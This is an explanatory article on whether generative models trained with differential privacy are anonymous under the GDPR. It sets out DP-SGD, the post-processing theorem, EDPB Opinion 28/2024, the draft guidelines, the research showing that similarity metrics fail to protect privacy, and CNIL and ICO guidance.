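# Differential privacy and the legal anonymity of generative models under the GDPR

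## Differential privacy, generative models and what anonymity means in EU law

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal information, does not apply to anonymous information, which is information that concerns no particular person. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether meeting the mathematical limit is enough to meet the legal standard for anonymity.

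Suppose a company in the EU holds several hundred thousand notes that doctors wrote about their patients. It trains a text generator on them, using differential privacy throughout, so that researchers can produce realistic but invented notes for teaching or testing software. The company now wants to put the model on a website where anyone can download it and use it for any purpose. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the release or to what downloaders do with the model itself. If the model is personal data, the company would be publishing health information about the patients and could not recall the downloaded copies.

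A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or records resembling those it was trained on. Most text generators are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the program takes part of a doctor's note, predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the word the doctor wrote, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve its next prediction. It repeats this a very large number of times. The resulting file contains only weights and no notes, but every weight was calculated from the notes. Anyone who has the file can run the model, inspect it or train it further.

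Such a file may contain records that the model memorised from its training data. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) points out that generative models sometimes reproduce individual training records exactly or nearly so, and that a model that has to be very accurate may even need to memorise outliers, such as the patients with rare diseases in a hospital's files.

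### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for statistical databases. It compares two runs of the same procedure, one with a person's data and one without. If an observer can hardly tell from the output which run produced it, the output reveals little that is specific to that person.

Take a randomised procedure M, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they are identical except for one unit of data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

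Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the company's case, M is the entire training run and its output is the file of weights. S can be any set of such files, for example all files that make the model complete a particular patient's name with the correct diagnosis. The inequality limits how much including that patient's notes in the training data can raise the probability of getting a file in S.

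Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio of the two probabilities. The limit grows exponentially with ε, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data, so the model would learn nothing. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) also gives the definition in terms of the errors made by an attacker who has the weights and guesses whether a given patient's notes were in the training data. If the attacker wrongly concludes that the notes were present for only 1% of the patients whose notes were absent, then at ε = 1 the attacker can correctly detect at most about 2.7% of the patients whose notes were present, plus δ, whatever else the attacker knows.

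Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the bound to fail. It has to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ at about 1/n, even though it would expose someone completely every time it ran. Epsilon and delta together make up the privacy budget.

Differential privacy compares neighbouring datasets, which differ by one unit of data called the privacy unit. Authors choose this unit differently. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe neighbours as datasets that differ in a single individual's data, while Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal mostly refer to a single training example. If a patient has forty notes in the dataset and each note is a training example, the first definition covers all forty together and the second covers each one separately. A privacy budget therefore means little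 unless the reader knows which privacy unit it applies to.

Two more features of the definition matter for the law. First, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal stress, it describes the training procedure. A private and a non-private training run could in principle produce the same file of weights, so nobody can establish the guarantee from the file alone. Second, the guarantee is relative to what could be learned without a person's data. If the notes show that a certain drug damages the liver, the model may learn this, and a reader may then draw conclusions about a neighbour who takes the drug. Differential privacy permits that, because the reader could have drawn the same conclusions if the neighbour's own notes had been missing.

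Differential privacy appeals to developers mostly because of the post-processing theorem, under which no later computation on the output can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

### How DP-SGD works

The simplest way to make a numerical result differentially private is to add random noise to it. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), a standard formula sets its variance at 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε², where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one unit of data can change the result. For a single release with ε at 0.5 and δ at one in 100,000, the noise has a standard deviation of almost ten times Δ.

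Neural networks pose a difficulty here, because their training has no natural Δ. One bizarre note can pull the weights a long way. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the usual method for training networks with this guarantee, gets round the difficulty by imposing a limit. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** The program draws a random batch, taking each training example with a small probability q. An outsider therefore does not know whether a given note took part in a given round.
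2. **Clip.** For each example in the batch the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that example changes with each weight. Ordinary training would average these at once. DP-SGD first measures the length of each gradient g and, if it exceeds a fixed limit C, shrinks it to length C, which amounts to multiplying g by min(1, C/‖g‖). No example can now shift the sum by more than C.
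3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error.
4. **Account.** Every round consults the data again and so spends more of the budget. A piece of software, the privacy accountant, works out the total ε for a chosen δ from q, σ and the number of rounds.

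The accounting rests on composition, the rule that privacy budgets add up when several outputs come from the same data. Simply adding the budgets for 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 each would give a total of 100, which is too high for a meaningful guarantee. Privacy accounting methods establish much lower totals by using the randomness of the sampling and the exact shape of the noise. The standard analysis is also cautious in one respect, since it assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every round, while the company publishes only the final weights.

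Differential privacy reduces the quality of a model's output. The noise makes everything the model learns slightly less accurate, and clipping affects unusual notes most because their gradients tend to be large. A model trained with a small privacy budget will write a passable note about a broken wrist but a poor one about a disorder that only three patients in the country have. Clipping and noise also protect those three patients, because they limit how much the model can learn from any one note.

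### Personal data and anonymous information

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must relate to someone, and it must be possible to pick that person out.

A person can be identified without a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, only one person may be doing both, and that combination identifies them there. This example comes from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national data protection authorities. A patient's age, village and rare diagnosis can identify them in the same way, so the company cannot make its notes anonymous simply by deleting the names.

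Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, the principles of data protection do not apply to anonymous information. This includes information that never related to an identifiable person and personal data altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. Deciding whether a person is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or by another person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The EDPB, following the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in reality, not zero. A recital is not binding on its own, but courts use it to interpret the articles, and Article 2(1) in any case excludes anonymous data by confining the regulation to personal data.

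None of this was written with neural networks in mind. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside Article 4(1). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that some such models are anonymous and some are not, and that the authorities have to examine each case.

### What depends on the answer

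If the company's weights are personal data, publishing them counts as processing and needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the patients' own interests do not override. Because Article 9(1) prohibits processing health data by default, the company would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). Patients could request access to their data under Article 15 and, in the situations that Article 17 lists, its erasure. Both requests would be hard to fulfil, since no single weight corresponds to a single patient and the company cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. Chapter V restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area, which is hard to comply with when anyone in the world can download the file. Anyone who downloads the model and uses it for their own purposes would normally become a controller too, with a controller's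 duties.

If the weights are anonymous, all these duties no longer apply to the model. This can be true even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer can demonstrate that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR would not apply to its later operation and that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The authority could still pursue the developer for the training.

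The GDPR still applies to the training in every case, because the company processed real patients' notes. According to the EDPB's draft guidelines, anonymising personal data itself requires a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9(2). If the anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purposes, the EDPB presumes that the earlier legal basis also covers it. A hospital that collected notes to treat people would struggle to rely on that presumption for a publicly released text generator. The controller must also tell patients that it will use their data to produce anonymous data, and keep records of how it did so.

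Anonymous weights do not make what users type into the model anonymous. A clinic that enters a living patient's details to get a summary is processing personal data. The weights can also lose their anonymity. Under the draft guidelines, data become personal once better attacks or newly available information make the likelihood of identification more than insignificant. If anyone can copy the weights, it would then be too late to recall them.

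### Who decides, and what weight EDPB texts carry

The company makes the first assessment, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. A national supervisory authority may then investigate. In the EDPB's view, the authority may find a breach of Article 5(2) if it cannot confirm from the company's documentation that the anonymisation measures were effective. The company can challenge the authority's decision before a national court, where patients can also bring claims. If the case depends on how to interpret the GDPR, the national court can refer the question to the CJEU, and a court of last instance generally must. The CJEU's interpretation is binding, but the national court applies it to the particular model.

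EDPB texts have less legal authority. The Board wrote Opinion 28/2024 for data protection authorities, which are to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, but courts are free to disagree with it. Meta asked the General Court, the CJEU's lower court, to annul an earlier EDPB opinion on "consent or pay" advertising. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024), the EDPB had adopted that opinion under Article 64(2), the same provision as Opinion 28/2024. The court dismissed the action and held that the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties", as reported in MLex's *Meta’s appeal against EU privacy watchdogs’ ‘consent or pay’ opinion rejected* (2025). Meta appealed in July 2025, so the final decision rests with the Court of Justice. Opinion 28/2024 still matters to developers in practice because the authorities that would investigate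 them are the ones that adopted it.

When national authorities disagree about a cross-border case, the Board can settle this kind of question with a binding decision under Article 65. According to the legal journal eucrim, it used this power in July 2021 to require the Irish authority to classify the results of WhatsApp's "lossy hashing" as personal data. WhatsApp had used the technique to turn the phone numbers of non-users into shortened codes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in February that a company directly concerned by such a decision can challenge it in the EU courts, and sent the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits. A dispute over a published model could take the same route.

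For now, the draft guidelines carry even less authority. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 to replace its predecessor's 2014 advice on anonymisation, and took comments until 30 October. It had not published a final version by early December 2026, so the wording may still change.

The legislation could change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate the text with the European Parliament, and until the two agree on a change, the current Article 4(1) applies to the company's weights.

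## The case that the mathematical guarantee is enough

On one view, the company in the example makes its model anonymous simply by training it with differential privacy and a small enough privacy budget. Nothing computed from the published weights can, by a theorem, depend on a patient's notes more than the budget allows. Proponents argue that a small budget therefore makes the chance of identifying a patient from the weights insignificant. On their reading of Recital 26, the weights are then anonymous, and so is anything that people later make from them.

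### The post-processing theorem

Let M be the training run, D the notes and M(D) the resulting weights. Let f be whatever a downloader does with the weights, such as generating a thousand notes, compressing the file or searching it for traces of a particular patient. By the post-processing theorem, if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is f(M(D)), with the same ε and δ.

Smith and Ullman (2021), in *Lecture 5*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose first that f involves no chance. Choose any set S of results, for example all those in which the downloader ends up with a certain patient's correct diagnosis. Some weight files lead f to a result in S and the rest do not. Let T be the set of files that do, which mathematicians call the preimage of S. Then f(M(D)) lies in S exactly when M(D) lies in T. T is a set of possible outputs of M, and the definition of differential privacy covers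 every such set, so

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

Smith and Ullman treat the case δ = 0, but the same steps work for any δ. The proof holds for any f, however long it takes to run, including one that no one has invented yet.

Text generators usually pick each word partly at random, so the proof must also cover a randomised f. We can treat the downloader as drawing all the random numbers, R, beforehand. Once R is fixed, f is deterministic and the inequality holds. It therefore also holds on average over R, provided that R is independent of the notes and of the noise added in training. Someone who knew that noise could subtract it and undo some of the protection. *A quick observation on the provenance of randomness in privacy* makes the related point that when a procedure chooses at random between two private methods, the odds of choosing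 each must not depend on the data.

The theorem's main condition is that f uses no further information from D. Downloaders can use any other information, including newspapers, social media profiles and their own memories of a patient. Training a second model on notes generated by the first also uses no more of the privacy budget. But if the company compares each generated note with the real ones and deletes those that look too similar, it has consulted D again, and the theorem no longer covers the result.

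### Why the attacker's knowledge does not matter

Smith and Ullman connect differential privacy's limit on output probabilities to a patient's worry that a neighbour will discover her diagnosis. The limit guarantees that an attacker will reach almost the same conclusions about her whether or not the procedure used her data. The attacker may still learn something new about her, but no useful study could rule that out, as the example of the drug that damages the liver showed. The EDPB's draft guidelines propose a similar comparison, with and without a person's records, for deciding whether an inference counts against anonymity.

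The promise follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The attacker's prior knowledge can be represented by a probability for every possible dataset. On seeing the weights, the attacker multiplies each probability by the probability that the dataset would have produced those weights, then divides by the total so the results add up to one. Leaving out one patient's notes changes each product, and therefore the total, by a factor of at most e^ε. The attacker's final beliefs can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

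At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.22. If an attacker would put the chance of a particular diagnosis at 1% using a model trained without the patient's notes, training with them can raise that estimate to at most about 1.2%. This assumes δ = 0. DP-SGD has a small positive δ, which adds a small chance that the bound fails.

The bound holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if that includes every other patient's notes, and however much computing power they have. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) contrasts it with two releases of supposedly anonymous data that failed when combined with outside information. Matching records to the public voter register exposed the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts, and matching viewing histories to the Internet Movie Database exposed Netflix subscribers. If Netflix had used a differentially private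 procedure, the movie database would have been no more useful against subscribers in the data than against people outside it.

### Releases that nobody can recall

This matters most for open weights. The EDPB's draft guidelines require an assessment of anonymity to consider both the technology available at the time and reasonably foreseeable developments. The EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) states that language models can already link free-text records at scale, which is a concern for anyone publishing a model trained on doctors' notes.

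The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, and the dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Differential privacy suits this requirement because its limit applies to every record, however unusual.

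A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it if attacks improve. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE conclude that a company has to apply every safeguard before publishing them. They compare two ways to prepare for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The company could test the model against a stronger attacker than it expects to meet. This leaves a margin for attackers with more information or computing power, but perhaps not for one with a better method. Similarly, the EDPB wrote in Opinion 28/2024 that successful testing against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Alternatively, the company could rely on differential privacy, which provides a bound that does not depend on the attack.

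Such a bound also seems to match what the EDPB calls the simplified approach to assessing anonymity, in which a company ignores differences in what recipients know and can do. If the data pass the tests even on that cautious assumption, the company can treat them as anonymous for everyone, without working out who might download the file. Brännvall and colleagues say that differential privacy "appears to fit" this approach because its bound holds for any recipient. They do not say that it is sufficient, and they leave open the conditions under which it could support a finding of anonymity. They also point out that the draft guidelines never mention differential privacy.

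### From legal risks to attacks

*When Synthetic Data Met Regulation* (Ganev, 2023), a short workshop paper, makes the legal claim outright. Ganev worked at Hazy, which sold software for generating synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). The paper starts from three risks that the EDPB's predecessor set out in its 2014 advice on anonymisation: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, uses the same list and requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote".

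Ganev argues that a generative model provides a little protection by itself, because no artificial record corresponds to one particular real record. The model may still memorise some of its training data, but differential privacy limits this even when the attacker is determined and well informed. Ganev concludes that the two techniques together reduce all three risks to the level the ICO requires, so the resulting data are anonymous. The post-processing theorem then allows people to reuse the model without further leakage. If the model generates a record very similar to a real one, Ganev does not count that as a privacy violation, since the model could have generated it without being trained on the real one.

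Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) extend the argument from synthetic data to the model itself, which is what the company wants to publish. They match each legal risk with a kind of attack that researchers can carry out.

| Risk | Corresponding attack | What differential privacy limits |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: compare the model's behaviour with and without one person's record | How much that record can change the behaviour |
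| Linkability | Membership inference: guess whether a known person's record was in the training data | How far the guesses can beat chance |
| Inference | Attribute inference: use known details about a person to predict an unknown one | How much more accurate the prediction becomes because the person was in the training data |
| All three | Reconstruction: recover a whole training record | How much the model can reveal about any one record |

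Matching attacks to risks is meant to give lawyers something they can test. If one of these attacks works, the developer has not dealt with the corresponding risk. Ganev and De Cristofaro do not claim that a failed attack shows the developer has dealt with it, because each attack represents only one form of its risk. For example, a model could withstand differencing and still produce a record whose combination of details fits only one person.

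For singling out, they also rely on a theorem by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim about a mathematical version of the legal concept. For the other risks, they cite experiments in which differential privacy made membership and attribute inference less successful, including against outliers. They also cite mathematical bounds on reconstruction, one of which applies even to an attacker who knows every training record except the one under attack.

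Both papers deal with tables, in which each person has a row of values. The experiments they cite are therefore weaker evidence about a model trained on doctors' notes, where a single patient may appear in many long texts. The theorem applies to both text and tables, so the case for the company's model depends mainly on the mathematics.

### Why similarity metrics do not offer the same protection

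Many developers use a simpler method to show that their synthetic data are private. They measure the distance between the data and the training records, and treat a large enough distance as a sign of safety. They set the threshold by comparing these distances with those for real records held out of training.

The most common measure is distance to closest record, the distance between a record in one dataset and its nearest neighbour in another. Developers usually look at the closest 5% of cases. The dataset passes if the artificial records are at least as far from the training data as real records that the developers set aside. One related test counts exact copies, and another compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined twelve suppliers and found that five offered no differential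 privacy and relied on checks of this kind.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) traces the similarity tests to the idea that a generator must be protecting privacy if it does not copy its training data, and adds that developers rarely explain why they use similarity in this way. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) finds that the tests can miss a serious leak about one person because they summarise many records at once. They can also raise a false alarm when real records naturally lie close together. For example, a model might produce a near copy of a patient's note about a broken wrist because such notes are all alike.

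Ganev and De Cristofaro give two examples of datasets that pass all three tests and should never be published. The first is an exact copy of the real records that the developer set aside. Its distances match the benchmark exactly because those records are the benchmark, but publishing it would expose half of the people in the original data. The second contains every outlier in the training data, changed very slightly, along with a huge number of copies of one harmless value. The copies dominate the statistics and hide the outliers.

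These examples are artificial, but Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found the same weakness in the output of ordinary generators. They trained three older types of generator on three public datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all the similarity tests. They then picked 100 unusual records in each combination and tried to tell whether the generator had trained on each one. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the attack scored above 0.8 for some records. It worked just as well on datasets that passed the tests as on those that failed.

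The problem also affected ordinary records. In one combination that Yao and colleagues examined in full, the attack scored at least 0.6 for a fifth of all the training records. They also tested two newer diffusion generators, which build records by gradually removing noise. Against these, the attack identified more than 10% of the training records it tested, with no false alarms. The average distance to the training data did not reliably show how vulnerable the data was. The largest correlation they reported, based on only a few models, was 0.47, and it was opposite to the expected direction, since more distant data was easier to attack.

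Publishing the scores creates a further risk. An attacker can add a known person's record to an artificial dataset and ask again for the number of exact copies. If the number rises, that record was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro did this with two requests and were right every time. They also reconstructed records they had never seen. They submitted an invented record together with many copies of another record whose distance they already knew, so they could use the overall score to calculate the invented record's distance. They then changed one value at a time until the distance fell to zero, and recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data.

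Training the generator with differential privacy did not stop this attack, because the developer calculates the scores from the original records without adding noise. The post-processing theorem does not cover scores calculated from those records. Developers could add noise to the scores, but every new score would use up some of the privacy budget.

A company that publishes its weights but keeps all similarity scores private would not be open to this attack. The results of Yao and colleagues would still be a concern, since their attacks did not use the scores. The tests also apply to only one batch of generated records, whereas anyone who has the weights can generate as many batches as they like. Differential privacy applies to the training run, so it covers every batch.

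### A more cautious conclusion

Ganev and De Cristofaro's 2026 paper is more careful than Ganev's original claim. It still rejects similarity metrics, but it says that differential privacy can achieve sufficient anonymisation only "in appropriate contexts" and when developers apply it properly. According to the paper, researchers and regulators have not agreed on how small the privacy budget must be, or on how successful an attack must be before a model stops being anonymous. The paper also warns that developers who want useful results may choose budgets too large to give meaningful protection, and that even well-tested software can contain unnoticed errors that weaken the guarantee.

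These qualifications leave the theorem untouched and concern only its use as a legal argument. Training with differential privacy is not enough by itself to place the company's model outside the GDPR. For that, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. A conclusion about a patient counts against anonymity only if it depends on that patient's own data.
2. The company's ε and δ are small enough to make the likelihood of identifying any patient insignificant.
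3. The privacy unit covers everything about one person in the dataset, rather than a single note.
4. Later users work only with the weights and with information from elsewhere, and never return to the original notes.
5. A limit that holds for every possible recipient is enough for all the people whose ability to identify patients matters in law.
6. The training software did what the mathematics assumes, and the company can prove it.
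7. A guarantee about the training procedure can settle the legal status of the particular file that it produced.

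## The case that anonymity must be judged model by model

Europe's data protection authorities hold that no training method by itself determines a model's legal status, so a company has to show that the particular model it wants to publish is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out this position in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024, which answered a question from the Irish authority.

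### Why a trained model may still hold personal data

Most models are used to draw conclusions about people other than those in their training data. The company, for example, wants its generator to write about invented patients. The EDPB accepts this, but points out that such a model may still have "absorbed" personal data in its weights, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original records. Information that only a machine can read still relates to a person if software can find and extract it, and the Board reasons the same way about weights. The extracted information can be personal data even if it is wrong, for example if the model blends a real patient's notes with other people's and outputs an incorrect diagnosis for her.

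A model is not anonymous if someone can obtain information about the people in its training data by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB cites research that extracted such information from some models, and notes that users can also come across it by accident. This evidence shows only that some models fail the test, so the EDPB requires a separate assessment of each one. Hamburg's data protection authority disagrees, arguing that model weights hold no personal data at all.

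### The two likelihoods

The company has to show that the likelihood of somebody with the weights extracting personal data about a patient directly from them, including by statistical methods, is insignificant. It has to show the same for the likelihood of somebody obtaining such data by querying the model, intentionally or not. The EDPB applies both tests to every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough.

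Filters that block certain answers help only with queries. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filter.

How closely the authority examines a model depends on who can access it. The EDPB contrasts a model that only a firm's employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for the two. The authority should also consider people who were never meant to have access, what other information they could obtain and at what cost, and how technology is developing. Because the company plans to publish its model's weights, the authority can expect extensive testing.

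The EDPB expects nearly every model to need a "thorough evaluation". The phrase comes from the 2014 advice on anonymisation, which required such an evaluation whenever a dataset failed to rule out singling out, linking or inference. The EDPB told authorities to apply the most recent guidance on anonymisation, so the three criteria in its draft guidelines of July 2026 would replace the older ones once the guidelines are final.

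### What counts as evidence

The EDPB lists the evidence that an authority may consider, starting with the choice of training data. The authority should ask whether the developer picked suitable sources, left out inappropriate ones, considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and filtered out personal data it did not need. For models trained on web pages, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a consultation draft, suggest excluding websites that by their nature contain certain types of data, filtering what remains, and replacing some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. These measures are meant to limit collection, but they also matter for anonymity, because nobody can extract a record that was never in the training set. The company could similarly strip names, addresses and record numbers from its notes before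 training.

Differential privacy comes up under the training method. Authorities should examine choices that may "significantly reduce or eliminate" identifiability. These include regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and, "crucially":

> whether the controller implemented appropriate and effective privacy-preserving techniques (e.g. differential privacy)

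The evidence list gives no further detail on the subject, such as a value for ε or δ, the privacy unit or post-processing. Both sides can still find some support in the wording. The EDPB accepted that a training method might remove identifiability altogether when it wrote "eliminate", but the words "appropriate and effective" leave room for the authority to find that a particular use of differential privacy was neither.

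The authority then looks at how the developer checked its work. It should consider audits, code reviews and any theoretical analysis of the chosen measures, including mathematical proofs. It should also consider the scope and quality of the attacks the developer tried on its own model. The documentation should record the kinds of attacker the developer had in mind, who ran the tests and how, and the results. It may also include the ratio of training data to parameters, because a large model trained on little data has more room to memorise.

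The EDPB adds that the presence or absence of any item on the list is not conclusive. A developer therefore does not have to use differential privacy if another approach protects people equally well. But a developer that does use it cannot show that its model is anonymous by citing the privacy budget alone.

### Models built to supply personal data

If a developer designs a model to provide personal data about the people it was trained on, the EDPB holds that the model cannot be anonymous. The Board requires no further inquiry and makes no exception for any training method. Its examples are a generator tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, and a model that answers questions about a named person with personal data from its training set.

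This seems to conflict directly with the mathematical argument, since a developer could train either model with differential privacy. Whether the conflict is real depends on the privacy unit.

Suppose the developer of the voice model chooses the whole person as the unit of privacy. Let S be the set of weight files that imitate this person convincingly. Without any of the person's recordings, training would practically never produce a file in S. With them, differential privacy limits the probability to at most e^ε times that near-zero probability, plus δ. Training would therefore nearly always produce a model that cannot imitate the person convincingly, so the developer would have no product.

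Now suppose the unit is a single recording, and there are 500 of them. At ε = 0.1, removing one recording changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Removing all 500 can change it by a factor of up to e^50, which is more than a billion billion. The model can therefore learn the voice from what the recordings have in common without violating the guarantee for any single recording. The developer then has a valid proof of differential privacy for a model that is plainly personal data.

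The same reasoning applies to a model that answers questions about named patients. With the patient as the unit and a small budget, it could answer questions about the patients in its training data hardly better than if it had never seen their notes. If it answers them well, then the budget is large, the unit is too small, or something went wrong in training. The rule and the theorem therefore lead to the same conclusion wherever the guarantee covers the whole person with a small budget. They could lead to different conclusions only for a product that was built to reveal personal data but fails to do so. The EDPB's rule would still apply to that product because of its design, although the reason for the rule, that such models "inherently" include personal data, would not.

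The company's own generator falls outside this rule, because its purpose is to invent patients.

### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB also considered what happens if a developer had no legal basis for training a model. If the model is demonstrably anonymous, the lack of a legal basis does not affect later use of the model. This gives the developer an advantage over one whose model still contains personal data.

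If the model is not anonymous, an order to delete the unlawfully processed data would also stop the developer from using them in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts in the assessment. Another organisation that takes over the model has to check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. None of this applies to an anonymous model, so a developer with a weaker legal basis for the training has more to gain from anonymity.

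That can benefit patients, because it rewards developers for investing in strong protection. But it also rewards developers that collect data without permission and count on anonymisation to make the result usable. Developers also have a reason to overstate how well the anonymisation worked, and they write the documentation on which the authority relies.

The EDPB limits the incentive by requiring more than a mere assertion of anonymity and by preserving authorities' powers over the training itself. Authorities can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The Board does not explain whether such an order could reach a model that is already anonymous. The GDPR's erasure power, in Article 58(2)(g), concerns personal data, so the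 developer would have a good argument against it. If the weights are open, even a valid order would come too late for copies already downloaded, which leaves the fine as the main deterrent. Under Article 83, the fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision under which data processed in breach of data protection rules cannot be used at all.

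The company should also be careful about relying on this part of the Opinion. The EDPB confined it to breaches of Articles 5(1)(a) and 6, and did not analyse Article 9, which covers special categories of data, including health data. The EDPB has not said that the same logic holds for a breach of Article 9, though it ought to hold, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, however it was produced.

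### From the 2014 advice to current guidance

The regulators' caution about differential privacy goes back to 2014, when the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, reviewed the main anonymisation techniques. It described differential privacy as a way of answering queries about a database the controller keeps, with noise added to each answer. It worried that someone could combine many answers to learn about one person, so it advised controllers to log every query and not to use the technique for open search engines where they could not trace who was asking.

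The Working Party rated each technique by whether singling out, linking and inference remained a risk. Differential privacy was the only one rated "may not" for all three, while every other technique got at least one "yes". But the Working Party concluded that no technique met the three criteria with certainty. It also held that query answers remain personal data as long as the controller keeps the original database and can identify people in them. On that view, the company would have to delete the notes to make its model anonymous. This raises the separate question of who must be unable to identify people from a model for it to count as anonymous.

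The warning about repeated questions does not apply to published weights. Someone who asks the company's model a million questions does not query the notes themselves, so by the post-processing theorem the questions use none of the privacy budget. The warning would apply again if the company trained a new model on the same notes every year. The ICO's *Differential privacy* gives a similar example in which a yearly release takes ten queries at ε = 0.1 each. Each release adds 1 to the total ε, which reaches 5 after five years.

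The ICO applies British law, which still resembles the GDPR, and its guidance does not bind anyone in the EU. It is more willing than the Working Party was to call the results of differential privacy anonymous. The ICO says differential privacy can anonymise personal information if the controller adds enough noise, but "does not necessarily result in anonymous information". The controller has to set the budget case by case, considering factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the size of the population. If some risk remains, the controller should adjust the budget and reassess the risk until it is remote. That guidance is under review because of new legislation. According to the ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), differential privacy protects people from what others can infer from the output, but synthetic data alone do not.

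France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published the most detailed instructions for AI developers. It issued them in French in July 2025 (MLex, *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability*, 2025) and in English in January 2026, as *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse its status under the GDPR, and in most cases the analysis must include the results of attacks on the model.

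The developer goes through a list of warning signs to decide whether the model must be tested with attacks. One sign is a training algorithm without a guarantee such as differential privacy. The company would avoid that one, provided its privacy budget is at an "acceptable" level, which the CNIL does not quantify. Several others would remain, because doctors' notes contain precise details and describe unusual patients, and the CNIL also lists models designed to generate text resembling their training data. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model that predicts lung cancer needs testing only because a few patients come from thinly represented areas. Even a developer who finds no warning signs cannot rule out the need for tests.

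Another of the CNIL's examples closely resembles the company's project. A hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text, but none from the reports. The hospital may stop testing and assume that attackers can extract the reports just as easily, or it may test this with harder attacks. Either way, the model contains personal data. Using differential privacy only for the medical reports would not have changed this, because the guarantee would not have covered the people in the public text. The company would face the same problem if its generator had first learned from public text without differential privacy.

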